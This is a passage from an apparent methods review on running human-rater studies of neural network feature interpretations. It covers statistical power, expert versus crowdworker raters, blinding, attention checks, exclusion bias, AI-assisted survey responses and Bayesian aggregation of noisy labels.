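The published error bars allow a rough estimate. They extend two standard errors to either side of an average over participants. In Experiment I the bar of ±4 points for synthetic images therefore implies a standard deviation between people of about 2 × √10 ≈ 6 points, and the bar of ±2 points for natural images implies about 3. Suppose the standard deviation in Experiment II was 5 points. The standard error of the difference between 13 laypeople and 10 experts is then

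5 × √(1/13 + 1/10) ≈ 2.1 points.

The square root of F gives the observed difference in standard errors. Here it is 0.77, which means one group scored about 1.6 points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points in favour of the lower-scoring group to 6 points in favour of the higher-scoring one. The experiment had an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true difference was at least about 6 points, or 1.2 standard deviations. Experts could be several points better than laypeople, or somewhat worse, without the experiment detecting it. Differences of that size matter in this field, since the original scores of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 in Colin and colleagues' study were only 3 points apart.

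Showing that experts and laypeople perform alike requires an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out an advantage of that size or more for experts, and the other does the same for laypeople. Both tests must succeed, which means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin.

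With a margin of 3 points, Experiment II could not have passed. Its 90% interval extends 3.6 points to either side of the observed difference, so even a difference of zero would have been inconclusive. If the groups truly were equal, a study would need about 48 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing.

When comparing methods, however, each group's average performance matters less than whether both groups show the same difference between methods, and the evidence on that is stronger. Every participant answered questions with both natural and synthetic images, so differences between people largely cancel, and natural images had a clear advantage (F(1,21) = 230.2). This advantage did not differ significantly between experts and laypeople (F(1,21) = 0.4, p = 0.53). It was about 9 points with a single example image and 19 points with the fullest display. If it averaged 14 points,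 these F values imply that the two groups' advantages differed by roughly 1 point and probably by no more than 5, so either group alone would have ranked natural images first.

### Crowdworkers and two authors

Crowdworkers don't have a researcher beside them as laypeople in a laboratory do. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore repeated the main comparison of Experiment I on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They used nine of the original 45 features and 260 workers, half of whom saw natural examples and half synthetic ones. Workers were right 84% of the time with natural images and 65% with synthetic ones.

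The two image types ranked in the same order as in Experiment I, but both scores were lower and the gap was 19 points instead of 10. Less practice may explain some of the drop, since each worker answered only nine main questions after two practice ones. But Experiment II had also produced a 19-point gap in the laboratory (91% against 72%), with the same display and a different sample of features. The size of the gap evidently depends on which features a study includes as well as on who rates them. A score from one group of raters is therefore a poor baseline for a method that another group judged.

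The main experiment in the 2021 study used a harder task. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square patch covering a different spot, and chose the copy that would activate the feature more. Of 323 crowdworkers, the researchers kept 250 who passed their quality checks, 50 for each of five conditions. Workers were right 60% of the time in the one condition without example images, and 66% to 67% of the time with each kind of example.

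These low scores might mean that the crowdworkers were not trying. To check, the two first authors answered all the questions themselves, 900 each, and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. Besides knowing neural networks, they had designed the task and saw the same photographs repeatedly across conditions, so their lead probably overstates what expertise alone would add. The task was hard, and replacing the workers with experts would not have raised the scores much. Still, a lead of up to 6 points is nearly as large as the 7 points that example images added, so if authors judged one method and crowdworkers another, the difference in raters alone could produce a sizeable gap between the methods.

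The workers also agreed with each other more often than their accuracy would suggest. Zimmermann and colleagues report average kappas between pairs of participants of up to 0.40, which in a two-alternative forced choice corresponds to agreement on about 70% of the questions. Two people who are each right 67% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on only 56%, for a kappa of 0.12, so the workers must have been relying on the same cues, which were sometimes wrong.

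In the study, always choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible gives 63% accuracy without any information about the feature. Workers' choices agreed most closely with a program that predicts where people look in a photograph. Some of the agreement among workers therefore probably reflects a shared sense of what is important in a picture. Without a condition in which workers see no examples, researchers could easily mistake this agreement for an understanding of the feature.

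In a pilot test, Hoyle and colleagues found higher agreement among crowdworkers recruited through Prolific than among those recruited through Mechanical Turk. A laboratory result about laypeople may therefore apply better to workers on one platform than to those on another.

### Features that require subject knowledge

Suppose one crowdworker in ten can recognise lichens. In a six-image intruder task, that worker finds the intruder 95% of the time and everyone else guesses, with a 17% chance of being right, so a lichen feature scores about 25% (0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 17%). Among botanists it would score 95%. Now suppose that 5% of method A's features and 20% of method B's require such specialist knowledge, and that all the others score 95%. Crowdworkers would put A ahead by about 11 points, although raters who knew each subject would find no difference. Hiring ten times as many crowdworkers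 would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the 11-point gap.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) warn that a crowdsourced study like theirs might favour simpler descriptions of neurons over ones that need domain knowledge. Their crowdworkers read a description of a neuron and marked the images that fitted it. A description scored well if the marked images were the ones that activated the neuron. Workers made errors on about 13% of images, even for concepts as simple as "lizard". The researchers add that judging features in a specialised field may require expert raters.

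The workers' lack of specialist knowledge is unlikely to explain why the best of the five methods, which was restricted to a single concept from a fixed list, beat two methods in which language models write freer and often more detailed descriptions. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the workers with SigLIP, an AI model that matches images to text, the same method came first in both vision models. In one of them, ResNet-50, the workers ranked one of the language-model methods higher than SigLIP did. The researchers attribute the result to the language models describing only the strongest activations and sometimes being far off. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, though, where specialist knowledge matters less than in medicine or biology.

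In their study of topic models, Hoyle and colleagues asked workers with each question whether they were familiar with most of the words. Workers said yes more than 90% of the time for two of the three models, but only 70% of the time for the third, a neural model called D-VAE. One of its topics consisted of "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae". On a three-point scale of how related the words are, workers who knew the words gave it 2.6 on average and the others gave it 2.1. That difference of 0.5 is larger than the range of the models' average ratings, 2.5 to 2.8.

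When the researchers dropped the answers of workers unfamiliar with the words, D-VAE improved substantially in both the share of intruders found and the share of topics rated "very related". D-VAE also had clearly the best automatic coherence scores, which tended to be higher for topics with unfamiliar words. The workers' unfamiliarity with some words therefore explained part of the conflict between the automatic scores and the human judgments, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models after the filtering.

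The familiarity filter is inexpensive and easy to copy, but it may bias the scores because workers reported their familiarity on the same screen as their answers. Someone who can't see what a set of words has in common may be more inclined to call them unfamiliar, even when the topic is incoherent. Dropping those answers would then raise the scores of bad topics too, and the method with the most "unfamiliar" answers would benefit most. A study can reduce this risk by testing vocabulary or subject knowledge before the main task, and by publishing the scores with and without the filter.

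Crowdworkers can also miss a topic whose words are all familiar. Only 23% of workers found the intruder in a topic that included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "broker" and "listed", barely above the 17% expected from guessing. The topic came from property listings in the *New York Times*, and its words belong together for readers who know those listings. Hoyle and colleagues argue that researchers should decide who the relevant readers are before they measure coherence. For a feature that a hospital will use, those readers are clinicians. If the claim is that ordinary people can follow what a network is doing, a low score from crowdworkers is evidence against it.

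The choice of rater is becoming more pressing as researchers apply sparse autoencoders to medical images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) describes a test in which the AI model MedGemma 27B writes a description of a feature from five images. The score is the description's rank among five candidates, four of which belong to other features, so chance gives an average rank of 3. The test covers the 100 features that look most consistent on an automatic measure. A good rank shows that a description fits its images better than the alternatives do, but the alternatives come from randomly chosen features, so a description could rank first by naming the right body part. The test does not show whether a radiologist would recognise the images as showing one clinical finding.

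Radiologists do not necessarily agree with each other. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists said whether they fully agreed with the findings that AI models had listed for 1,000 chest X-rays. The kappa between individual radiologists and the majority vote was 0.62, which the paper calls substantial. However, each radiologist's own vote counts towards the majority, which inflates the figure. The paper defines a majority as two or more votes, which suggests that three radiologists read each image. If so, radiologists who voted by coin toss would have a kappa of 0.50 with the majority, and a kappa of 0.62 would correspond to only about 0.25 between pairs of radiologists.

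The radiologists agreed more closely on specific questions. For nine individual findings, kappa with the majority exceeded 0.7, and it reached 0.81 for hiatal hernia. A study that recruits specialists still needs several per feature, and will probably get more consistent answers by asking about a named finding than by asking for overall approval.

### Authors as raters

In many interpretability studies, including those by Paulo and Belrose and by Bricken and colleagues, the authors rate features themselves because they are available, motivated and already trained. Careful authors can produce better data per judgment than crowdworkers who have seen two practice questions. But with only one or two raters, researchers cannot measure how much the scores depend on who does the rating, and authors have an interest in the result.

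Authors may also be less skilled at rating than they assume. Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Proven*, studied AI models that estimate the distance to each point in a photograph. Their raters judged why a model had failed in a particular region, such as because of a thin object or a reflective surface. Although the study does not concern network features, it is useful here because three authors and two outsiders performed the same judgment task. Each rater first completed 20 practice items with feedback, and the researchers compared these answers with a reference based on existing annotations of the images.

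| Rater | Background | Match with the practice reference | Median time per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | author | 50% | not available |
| R2 | author | 55% | 8.2 seconds |
| R3 | author | 65% | 10.7 seconds |
| R4 | outsider | 65% | 4.3 seconds |
| R5 | outsider | 80% | 4.0 seconds |

The authors matched the reference on 34 of their 60 practice items (57%) and the outsiders on 29 of 40 (73%). With so few items, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the authors scoring about 3 points higher to the outsiders scoring 35 points higher. The reference is also approximate. For example, it treats walls and ceilings as a stand-in for surfaces without texture. The table therefore does not show that outsiders are better, but it also does not support the idea that the people who design a set of categories apply them best.

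The authors did not share a common understanding of the categories either. Across the 300 regions in the main study, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.19 among the three authors and 0.32 among all five raters. Ali and colleagues added the outsiders after a first analysis of the authors' ratings, so chance or their own choices could have affected the result. They limited this risk by fixing the final analysis before the last outsider began and by publishing the results for each set of raters. The highest alpha, 0.48, came from a set of three raters that they picked after seeing the first results, so it is the least trustworthy of the three figures.

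Authors are most useful as raters for checking the task itself. If even they can't find the intruders, more attentive crowdworkers won't help. Zimmermann and colleagues used their own answers for this check. Authors' scores are weaker as the only evidence that their method is better, particularly when raters assign grades. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, raising one feature in ten by a single step adds 0.1 to a method's average, and published differences between methods can be that small. An intruder task is less open to this bias because a lenient rater can't make a wrong answer correct, but an author might still spend longer on questions about the favoured method.

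### Blinding to the method and to the hypothesis

Raters are blind to the method if they do not know which method produced the feature they are rating. A study achieves this by showing all features in the same format, mixing the methods in random order, and withholding the record of which method produced each feature until the raters have finished. Raters are blind to the hypothesis if they do not know what result the researchers expect. Authors who act as raters can be blind to the method, but they almost always know the expected result.

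Existing studies often blind raters to the method or to the hypothesis, but not to both. The author who rated features for Bricken and colleagues was blind to the method but knew what result the team hoped to show. Borowski and colleagues' participants did not know the aim of the study, but they could easily see whether the example images were photographs or synthetic. Ali and colleagues blinded raters by hiding the labels that their system had assigned, so that raters could not simply agree with those labels.

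Hiding the method's name may not blind a rater who has spent months looking at neurons with mixed responses, because they may recognise another one immediately. A study can test for this by asking raters to guess the source of each feature. If a rater guesses correctly for 28 of 40 features, where chance would give 20, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is under 1%. The rater may have noticed a formatting detail that reveals the source, which the researchers should remove. But the rater may also have correctly assumed that the coherent features came from the new method, in which case the guesses reflect a real difference in quality. Asking raters to explain their guesses can help distinguish these two cases.

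When the methods look different, as photographs and synthetic images do, a study can assign each rater to just one method. Zimmermann and colleagues did this in their online experiments, so workers who saw synthetic images had no photographs to compare them with. But with this design, differences between raters no longer cancel out when the methods are compared. The same comparison used ten people in the laboratory and 260 online, partly for this reason and partly because each online worker answered far fewer questions.

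## Attention checks and the exclusion of raters

Online raters work unsupervised and usually earn a fixed fee per task, so some click through the questions without looking. Researchers try to detect these raters and drop their answers, which can remove a large part of the data. Zimmermann and colleagues, for example, collected 133,310 trials in their 2023 comparison of nine vision models on Mechanical Turk and kept 76,000, or 57%.

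### What each check detects

Before the main task, many platforms let researchers restrict a study to workers with a long record and a high approval rate, the share of their past work that was accepted. Researchers can also use comprehension questions to test whether participants understand the instructions. Another check is practice to a criterion, in which participants repeat sample questions until they get them all right, and the study excludes anyone who needs too many attempts.

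A catch trial is a question with an obvious answer, mixed in with the real ones. A wrong answer suggests that the rater was not paying attention. Researchers also examine how long raters took and whether they kept choosing the same position on the screen. Zimmermann and colleagues used nearly all of these checks.

| Check | Rule in the 2023 study | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Worker history | at least 2,000 approved tasks and 99% approval | people whose past work others rejected |
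| Practice | all sample questions right within three attempts | misunderstanding of the task |
| Catch trials | at least four of five right | random answers |
| Time | at least 15 seconds on the instructions; 135 to 2,500 seconds in total | rushing and long interruptions |
| Position | the same image, upper or lower, in no more than 90% of trials | pressing one button throughout |

The time limits are generous. Workers earned $2.79 at a target rate of $15 an hour, so the researchers expected the task to take about 11 minutes. The minimum of 135 seconds is a fifth of that, or less than three seconds for each of the 50 or more questions. The maximum is nearly four times the expected duration.

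### How many random clickers get through

A rater who guesses at random on five catch trials with two options each is equally likely to produce any of 32 patterns of right and wrong answers. One pattern has all five right and five have exactly four right, so the rater passes the four-out-of-five rule 6 times in 32, or 19% of the time. Requiring all five would cut this to 3%, but it would also exclude attentive raters who slip once. A rater with a 95% chance of getting each catch trial right passes the four-out-of-five rule 98% of the time and the stricter rule only 77% of the time.

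Raters who click at random are much less likely to pass catch trials when each trial has more options. In a six-image intruder task, a random clicker would get at least four of five catch trials right only about 0.3% of the time.

Participants also had to pass practice questions. A random clicker has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right on one attempt and a 9% chance of doing so within three. (The main text of the 2023 paper allows only two attempts, which would make it 6%.) If passing the practice questions and passing the catch trials are independent, 1.7% of random clickers pass both. The real figure may be higher, because participants received feedback on the practice questions and could remember the answers if the same questions were repeated.

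The position rule excludes people who press one button throughout and is harmless to everyone else, but it does not stop random clicking. A person choosing at random would pick the same position in more than 90% of 40 trials only about once in 50 million attempts. A minimum time excludes random clickers who hurry, but not those who click slowly.

Suppose 40% of recruits click at random and the rest pass every check. With catch trials alone, 11% of the accepted participants would be random clickers. Adding the practice rule would reduce this to about 1%.

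Catch trials are much worse at detecting raters who pay attention some of the time than those who click at random. A rater who looks properly at half the questions and guesses on the rest gets 75% of catch trials right and passes the four-out-of-five rule 63% of the time. Using ten catch trials and requiring eight correct answers would cut the pass rate from 19% to 5% for random clickers, but only from 63% to 53% for half-attentive raters. Much of the guessing that remains after screening therefore probably comes from raters whose attention lapses.

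### What guessing does to a comparison

If attentive raters answer correctly with probability p, the chance level is c, and a share f of all judgments are guesses, the observed score is

(1 − f)p + fc.

The term fc is the same for both methods, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it and leaves (1 − f) times the true gap. The sample needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so guessing multiplies the required sample by 1/(1 − f)².

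| Share of guesses | Observed gap if the true gap is 6 points | Required sample relative to no guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 1.23 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 1.56 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 2.04 |
| 40% | 3.6 | 2.78 |

The last column assumes that each judgment is as noisy as it would be without guessing. Guessing usually adds noise too, because right-or-wrong answers vary most when accuracy is near 50%. In the invented intruder study with true scores of 82% and 76%, a 20% share of guesses would raise the variance of the judgments by about a third. If all judgments were independent, the team would need 2.1 times as many instead of 1.56 times.

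Removing guessers takes fewer recruits than keeping them and collecting more data to compensate. If 20% of recruits guess throughout and a team can identify them all, it needs 1.25 times as many recruits to end up with the same number of attentive raters. Keeping the guessers would require at least 1.56 times as many. When only 5% guess, the two figures are 1.05 and 1.11. At that rate, a check that also removed one in ten attentive raters would raise the first figure to 1.17, which is more than the team would need if it kept the guessers.

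These calculations assume that guesses affect both methods equally, which is roughly true when every rater judges both. If each rater judges only one method, one group may contain more guessers, and that alone can create a gap between the methods' scores. In the six-point example, nine random clicks could explain method B's lower score.

### When exclusions bias the result

Most exclusion rules have a threshold that could reasonably have been different. A team could require three, four or five correct catch trials, or a minimum of 90 or 180 seconds instead of 135. If it tries several versions and reports the one that makes its method look best, the p-value is no longer valid. Five independent tests of two equally good methods would produce at least one significant result at the 5% level 23% of the time. Versions of one dataset overlap heavily, so the true figure is lower, but still above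 5%.

Researchers can avoid this by preregistering their exclusion rules, which means publishing them or filing them with a registry before collecting data. Zimmermann and colleagues also released the answers of the workers they excluded, so others can repeat the analysis with different thresholds.

Researchers sometimes have a good reason to change an exclusion rule after a study begins. In the preregistered study *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), 493 participants had to set two sliders to exact positions as an attention check. A few reported that a slider might have shifted slightly after they submitted their answer, so the researchers accepted positions up to two points off. The check still excluded 66 people. The researchers changed the rule because of a technical fault, not because of the results. When a rule changes this way, a study can report its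 findings under both versions to show whether the change affects them.

Checks can also remove attentive people who find the features hard. A study might exclude anyone who scores below 60% on 40 real questions. If attentive raters have an 80% chance of answering each question correctly for method A, almost all of them will pass. If the chance is 65% for method B, about a fifth will fail by bad luck, and those who remain will average nearly 68%. The measured gap between the methods will then be about 12 points instead of the true 15. Catch trials avoid this problem only if they are obvious to everyone and identical for both methods.

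Minimum response times carry a similar risk. People tend to answer faster when the common element in the images is obvious, so a high minimum could exclude attentive raters from the group that sees the more coherent features.

### Exclusions in a preregistered study

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people identify which attributes an image classifier relies on. The images showed two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks, and participants judged whether each of five attributes, such as colour or leg position, was relevant to the classifier. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers preregistered a first study with 50 people and a second with 240, and recruited participants through Prolific.

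Participants watched three tutorial videos and answered comprehension questions after each. Both studies automatically excluded people who failed a set of questions twice, skipped a video, exceeded the time limit or withdrew consent. New participants replaced the 63 people excluded from the first study and the 145 excluded from the second.

Two annotators then read the written justifications of everyone who had finished. They excluded people who had copied and pasted their answers or seriously misunderstood the task. This removed another 7 participants (14%) from the first study and 48 (20%) from the second. After all exclusions, the second study kept 192 of 385 participants, about half.

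The annotators agreed on whom to include with a kappa of 0.545 in the first study and 0.643 in the second. If each annotator flagged about 20% of the 240 participants in the second study, a kappa of 0.643 means that they disagreed about roughly 27 of them. They settled disagreements by discussion. A preregistered rule that requires judgment can still lead to different decisions about the same person.

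The second study compared three groups of 80. The baseline group saw images sorted by the classifier's output. Another group saw counterfactuals, which are images altered to show what would change the classifier's answer. The third saw image regions that an algorithm had grouped into concepts. The last column below shows what each group's average would have been if everyone the annotators excluded had scored 50%.

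| Group | Kept, out of 80 | Average score | Average with exclusions counted as 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71 | 80.8% | 77.3% |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5% | 76.7% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 36.9% |

The baseline group lost 9 people to exclusion, while the other two groups lost 18 and 21. If the type of explanation had no effect on exclusion, losses this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. A confusing explanation may have led attentive people to write confused answers, which the annotators took as a sign that those people had misunderstood the task. The annotators may also have been able to tell which explanation a person had seen, since participants mentioned things like highlighted regions.

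The main negative finding holds under any assumption about the excluded people. Even if all 21 from the concepts group had scored 100% and all 9 from the baseline group had scored 0%, the baseline would still lead by 72% to 50%. The counterfactuals' small lead over the baseline is much less secure. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.441), and it disappears if the excluded people are counted as guessing.

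Replacing excluded participants restores the planned group sizes but does not solve this problem. If everyone who finds one group's explanation hard drops out, the replacements who stay will again be people who find it easy. A study should therefore report how many people each check removed from each group and how many dropped out.

### Raters who use AI

Attention checks rely on careless raters giving poor answers, but a careless rater who passes the questions to an AI model may answer them well. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuum between participants who get AI help with some answers and those who hand the whole study to an AI agent that operates the browser.

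Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that full delegation is technically possible by building an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing isolated checks is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that verifies identities and tracks behaviour across studies. One of the five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

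Estimates of how often AI agents take part vary with the platform and the test. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, but about 16% of 400 on Mechanical Turk. The detector had flagged none of 124 surveys completed by people, but with so small a sample its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%. The responses it flagged at the 12 providers could therefore all have come from people. Westwood objected that outside researchers cannot check the detector.

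In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests, so those tests would have misidentified many humans as AI. The researchers kept five tests that worked well. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed any of the five, compared with 6.0% of respondents on Prolific and 41.0% on a service that drew on Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. Online participants can also fail by pasting text or looking up answers, so these percentages do not directly measure the share of AI agents.

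Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Zimmermann and colleagues had used history requirements to select workers there, so new studies will need other ways to select them.

The best evidence on occasional help from a chatbot comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of the submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate on Prolific could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services, or lower, because the study included only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly.

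A high approval rate would not have screened out these workers, because researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other answers from a fixed range, the kind of data most studies of network features collect. Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers covers only open-ended questions.

AI-generated answers affect a comparison differently from guesses. If a share g of the judgments come from a model, the observed gap is

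(1 − g) × (gap among people) + g × (gap for the model).

Suppose people score 6 points higher on method A, but the model scores 10 points higher on method B because it recognises lichens and other specialised subjects. If 1% of judgments come from the model, A still leads by 5.8 points. At 40%, B leads by 0.4 points. AI answers are especially a problem when a study uses human raters to validate a model judge, an AI model that answers the same questions. If some of the "human" answers come from a similar model, the study will overestimate how well people and the judge agree.

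Text judgments are more exposed to chatbot use than image judgments. Copying a few snippets into a chatbot takes seconds, and Claude's scores in Paulo and Belrose's intruder study were close enough to human scores that such answers would not stand out. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, reported use of language models approaches one third in text-heavy crowd work. Sehgal and colleagues found only 1% across all kinds of studies, so a platform's low average is a poor guide to the rate in a particular text task.

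Image tasks are harder to automate, at least with cheaper models. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran four inexpensive AI models through ten browser-based psychology experiments. Only 167 of 400 sessions passed all the completion checks. In a test of memory for pictures, none of the 25 sessions with enough data showed recognition above chance. The agents took up to ten times as long as people to respond. A tenfold delay would exceed the 2,500-second limit in the 2023 study, though a threefold delay would not. A more advanced model, run only once per experiment, completed more of the tasks and behaved more like people, so image tasks may not stay difficult for agents.

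Rilla and colleagues list several countermeasures, including asking participants not to use AI, blocking copy and paste, and recording typing patterns. None is reliable on its own. Supervised sessions offer the strongest verification but take much more staff time. A study of network features could combine a large online sample with a small supervised group that answers the same questions. Twenty supervised people answering 40 questions each would give 800 judgments and, at 80% accuracy, a standard error of about 1.4 points, or somewhat more after accounting for differences between people. That is precise enough to detect a large discrepancy in the average score, but not to confirm a gap of one or two points between methods.

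## Combining noisy judgments, and adding model judges

Screening removes most raters who click at random, but attentive raters also make mistakes. In an intruder task, occasional mistakes lower a feature's score only slightly. Mistakes matter much more when raters read a description of a feature, such as "lizard", and mark the images that fit it, because most descriptions fit very few images.

Suppose 1% of images show a lizard and raters mislabel 23% of images, with or without a lizard. Out of 10,000 images, 100 show a lizard, and a rater marks 77 of those as lizards. The rater also marks 2,277 of the other 9,900. Only 77 of the 2,354 marked images, or about 3%, show a lizard. With an error rate of 5%, the share would be 16%, and the error rate would have to fall to 1% for the share to reach half.

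These errors also shrink the score of a good description. If the score is the correlation between a feature's activation and the presence of the concept, random errors at a rate η multiply it by

(1 − 2η) × √(π(1 − π) / (p(1 − p))),

where π is the share of images that show the concept and p = π(1 − η) + (1 − π)η is the share that a rater marks. For a concept found in half of all images, a 23% error rate leaves 54% of the correlation. For a concept found in 1% of images it leaves 13%, so a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.06.

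### Three ways to combine ratings

The usual remedy is to collect several ratings of each image and combine them into one label. Averaging uses the share of raters who said "yes". Majority vote sets the label to 1 if more than half said "yes" and to 0 otherwise. Bayesian aggregation calculates the probability that the concept is present, given the ratings and how common the concept is. If k of m raters say "yes", each errs at a rate η, and a share β of images show the concept, this probability is

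β(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [β(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − β)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ].

The numerator is the probability that the concept is present and the raters answer as they did. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the concept is absent and the raters give the same answers.

Suppose three raters each have an error rate of 23%, a concept is present in 5% of images, and two of the raters say "yes" to an image. The numerator is 0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 = 0.0068, and the second term of the denominator is 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77 = 0.0387. The probability that the concept is present is therefore only 15%.

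| "Yes" answers out of 3 | Average | Majority vote | Bayesian, β = 5% | Bayesian, β = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.97 |

Majority vote reduces errors slowly. The majority of three such raters is wrong 13% of the time, so if a concept appears in 1% of images, only 6% of the images marked as positive would contain it. With nine raters per image, only 22% would. Bayesian aggregation uses no more information than a vote, but it gives doubtful images little weight instead of counting them as full positives.

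The formula treats all raters as equally accurate. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rates when the right answers are unknown. It starts with provisional labels, for instance from a majority vote, and counts how often each rater disagrees with them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

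The weights can make a large difference. A "yes" from a rater who errs 5% of the time multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.95/0.05 = 19, while a "no" from a rater who errs 40% of the time divides them by only 1.5. If one rater of the first kind said "yes" and two of the second kind said "no", a 5% probability would rise to 31%. If all three raters had the average error rate of 23%, the same answers would lower it to 2%. But the method needs many judgments per rater, and it can't detect a mistake that most raters share, so it would lower the weight of the few who answered correctly.

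### A crowdsourced comparison of neuron descriptions

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, used Bayesian aggregation to compare methods for describing neurons in vision models. They scored each description by its correlation with the neuron's activation across ImageNet's full validation set of about 50,000 images. Having three people label every image for one description would cost about $600, so they needed to use a sample.

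A random sample is inefficient because it contains few examples of the concept. If 1% of images show it, a sample of 180 has a 16% chance of containing none at all. For a single ImageNet class, which makes up 0.1% of the images, the chance is 84%. The researchers therefore used model-guided importance sampling, which picks images that probably matter most to the correlation. The method works in three steps:

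1. The image-matching model SigLIP estimates whether each image shows the concept.
2. The procedure draws images with a probability proportional to the absolute product of the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate, both measured from their averages and divided by their standard deviations. One draw in five ignores this and picks from all images at random.
3. Each answer counts in inverse proportion to how strongly the procedure favoured that image. An image with 20 times the usual chance of selection counts one twentieth as much.

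The random draws cap each image's weight at five times what it would be in a plain random sample, which limits the error when SigLIP misses an image that people recognise.

The technique reached a given accuracy with about one-thirteenth as many images, but the gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the neuron's concept. In simulations with 180 images per neuron, guided sampling cut the average error in the correlation from 68% of its true value to 9% for neurons whose concept SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For neurons whose concept SigLIP recognised little better than chance, the error was about 27% with either kind of sampling. A study of specialised features might therefore save few images. Sampling by the neuron's activation alone also saved many images, though fewer than guided sampling.

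Bayesian aggregation reduced the number of ratings per image by a further factor of about 3, for a combined reduction by a factor of about 40. The researchers tested two versions. One assumes that every concept is present in 5% of images, and the results hardly changed for values between 2% and 20%. The other uses SigLIP's estimate for each image as β, so the final label combines human and model judgment.

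The test of both techniques used nine Mechanical Turk raters, who labeled 600 images for each of 10 neurons in ResNet-50. The concepts came from ImageNet's classes, so existing labels could serve as the right answers. The raters were wrong about 23% of the time, even though each had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. They earned 5 cents per page of 15 images and spent roughly one second on each image.

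The raters' errors were not evenly spread. If every rater erred at random on 23% of images, Fleiss' kappa could not exceed (1 − 2 × 0.23)² = 0.29, but it was 0.395. Some images probably misled several raters at once, and raters may have missed the concept more often than they wrongly saw it. When raters share errors, more ratings of the same image help less than the formula predicts. However, a version of the formula that lets the error rate vary between images did slightly worse than the simple one. Three of the authors rated samples for the same 10 neurons and reached a kappa of 0.774. Much of the workers' disagreement was therefore avoidable.

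The main study covered 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two models, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Five methods described each neuron. CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Linear Explanations choose concepts from a list, while Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use language models to write the descriptions. Three raters labelled 180 images per description, for a total of 540,000 ratings that cost $2,160. The table gives the average correlation for each method under both versions of the aggregation.

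| Method | ResNet-50, β = 5% | ResNet-50, β from SigLIP | ViT-B/16, β = 5% | ViT-B/16, β from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations ranked first throughout. With SigLIP's estimates, it averaged 0.213 over the two models, compared with 0.146 for CLIP-Dissect, the second-best method. It was significantly better than every other method. When the labels came from human ratings and a fixed β, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer significant in either model (p = 0.06 and 0.43), and in ViT-B/16 the lead fell from 0.088 to 0.008.

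The larger lead calls for caution partly because Linear Explanations learned its descriptions from SigLIP's labels, so using a closely related version of SigLIP to help decide which images fit a description could favour that method. Three raters also can't easily outweigh SigLIP's estimate. If SigLIP puts the probability of a concept at 0.1%, three unanimous "yes" answers raise it only to about 4%.

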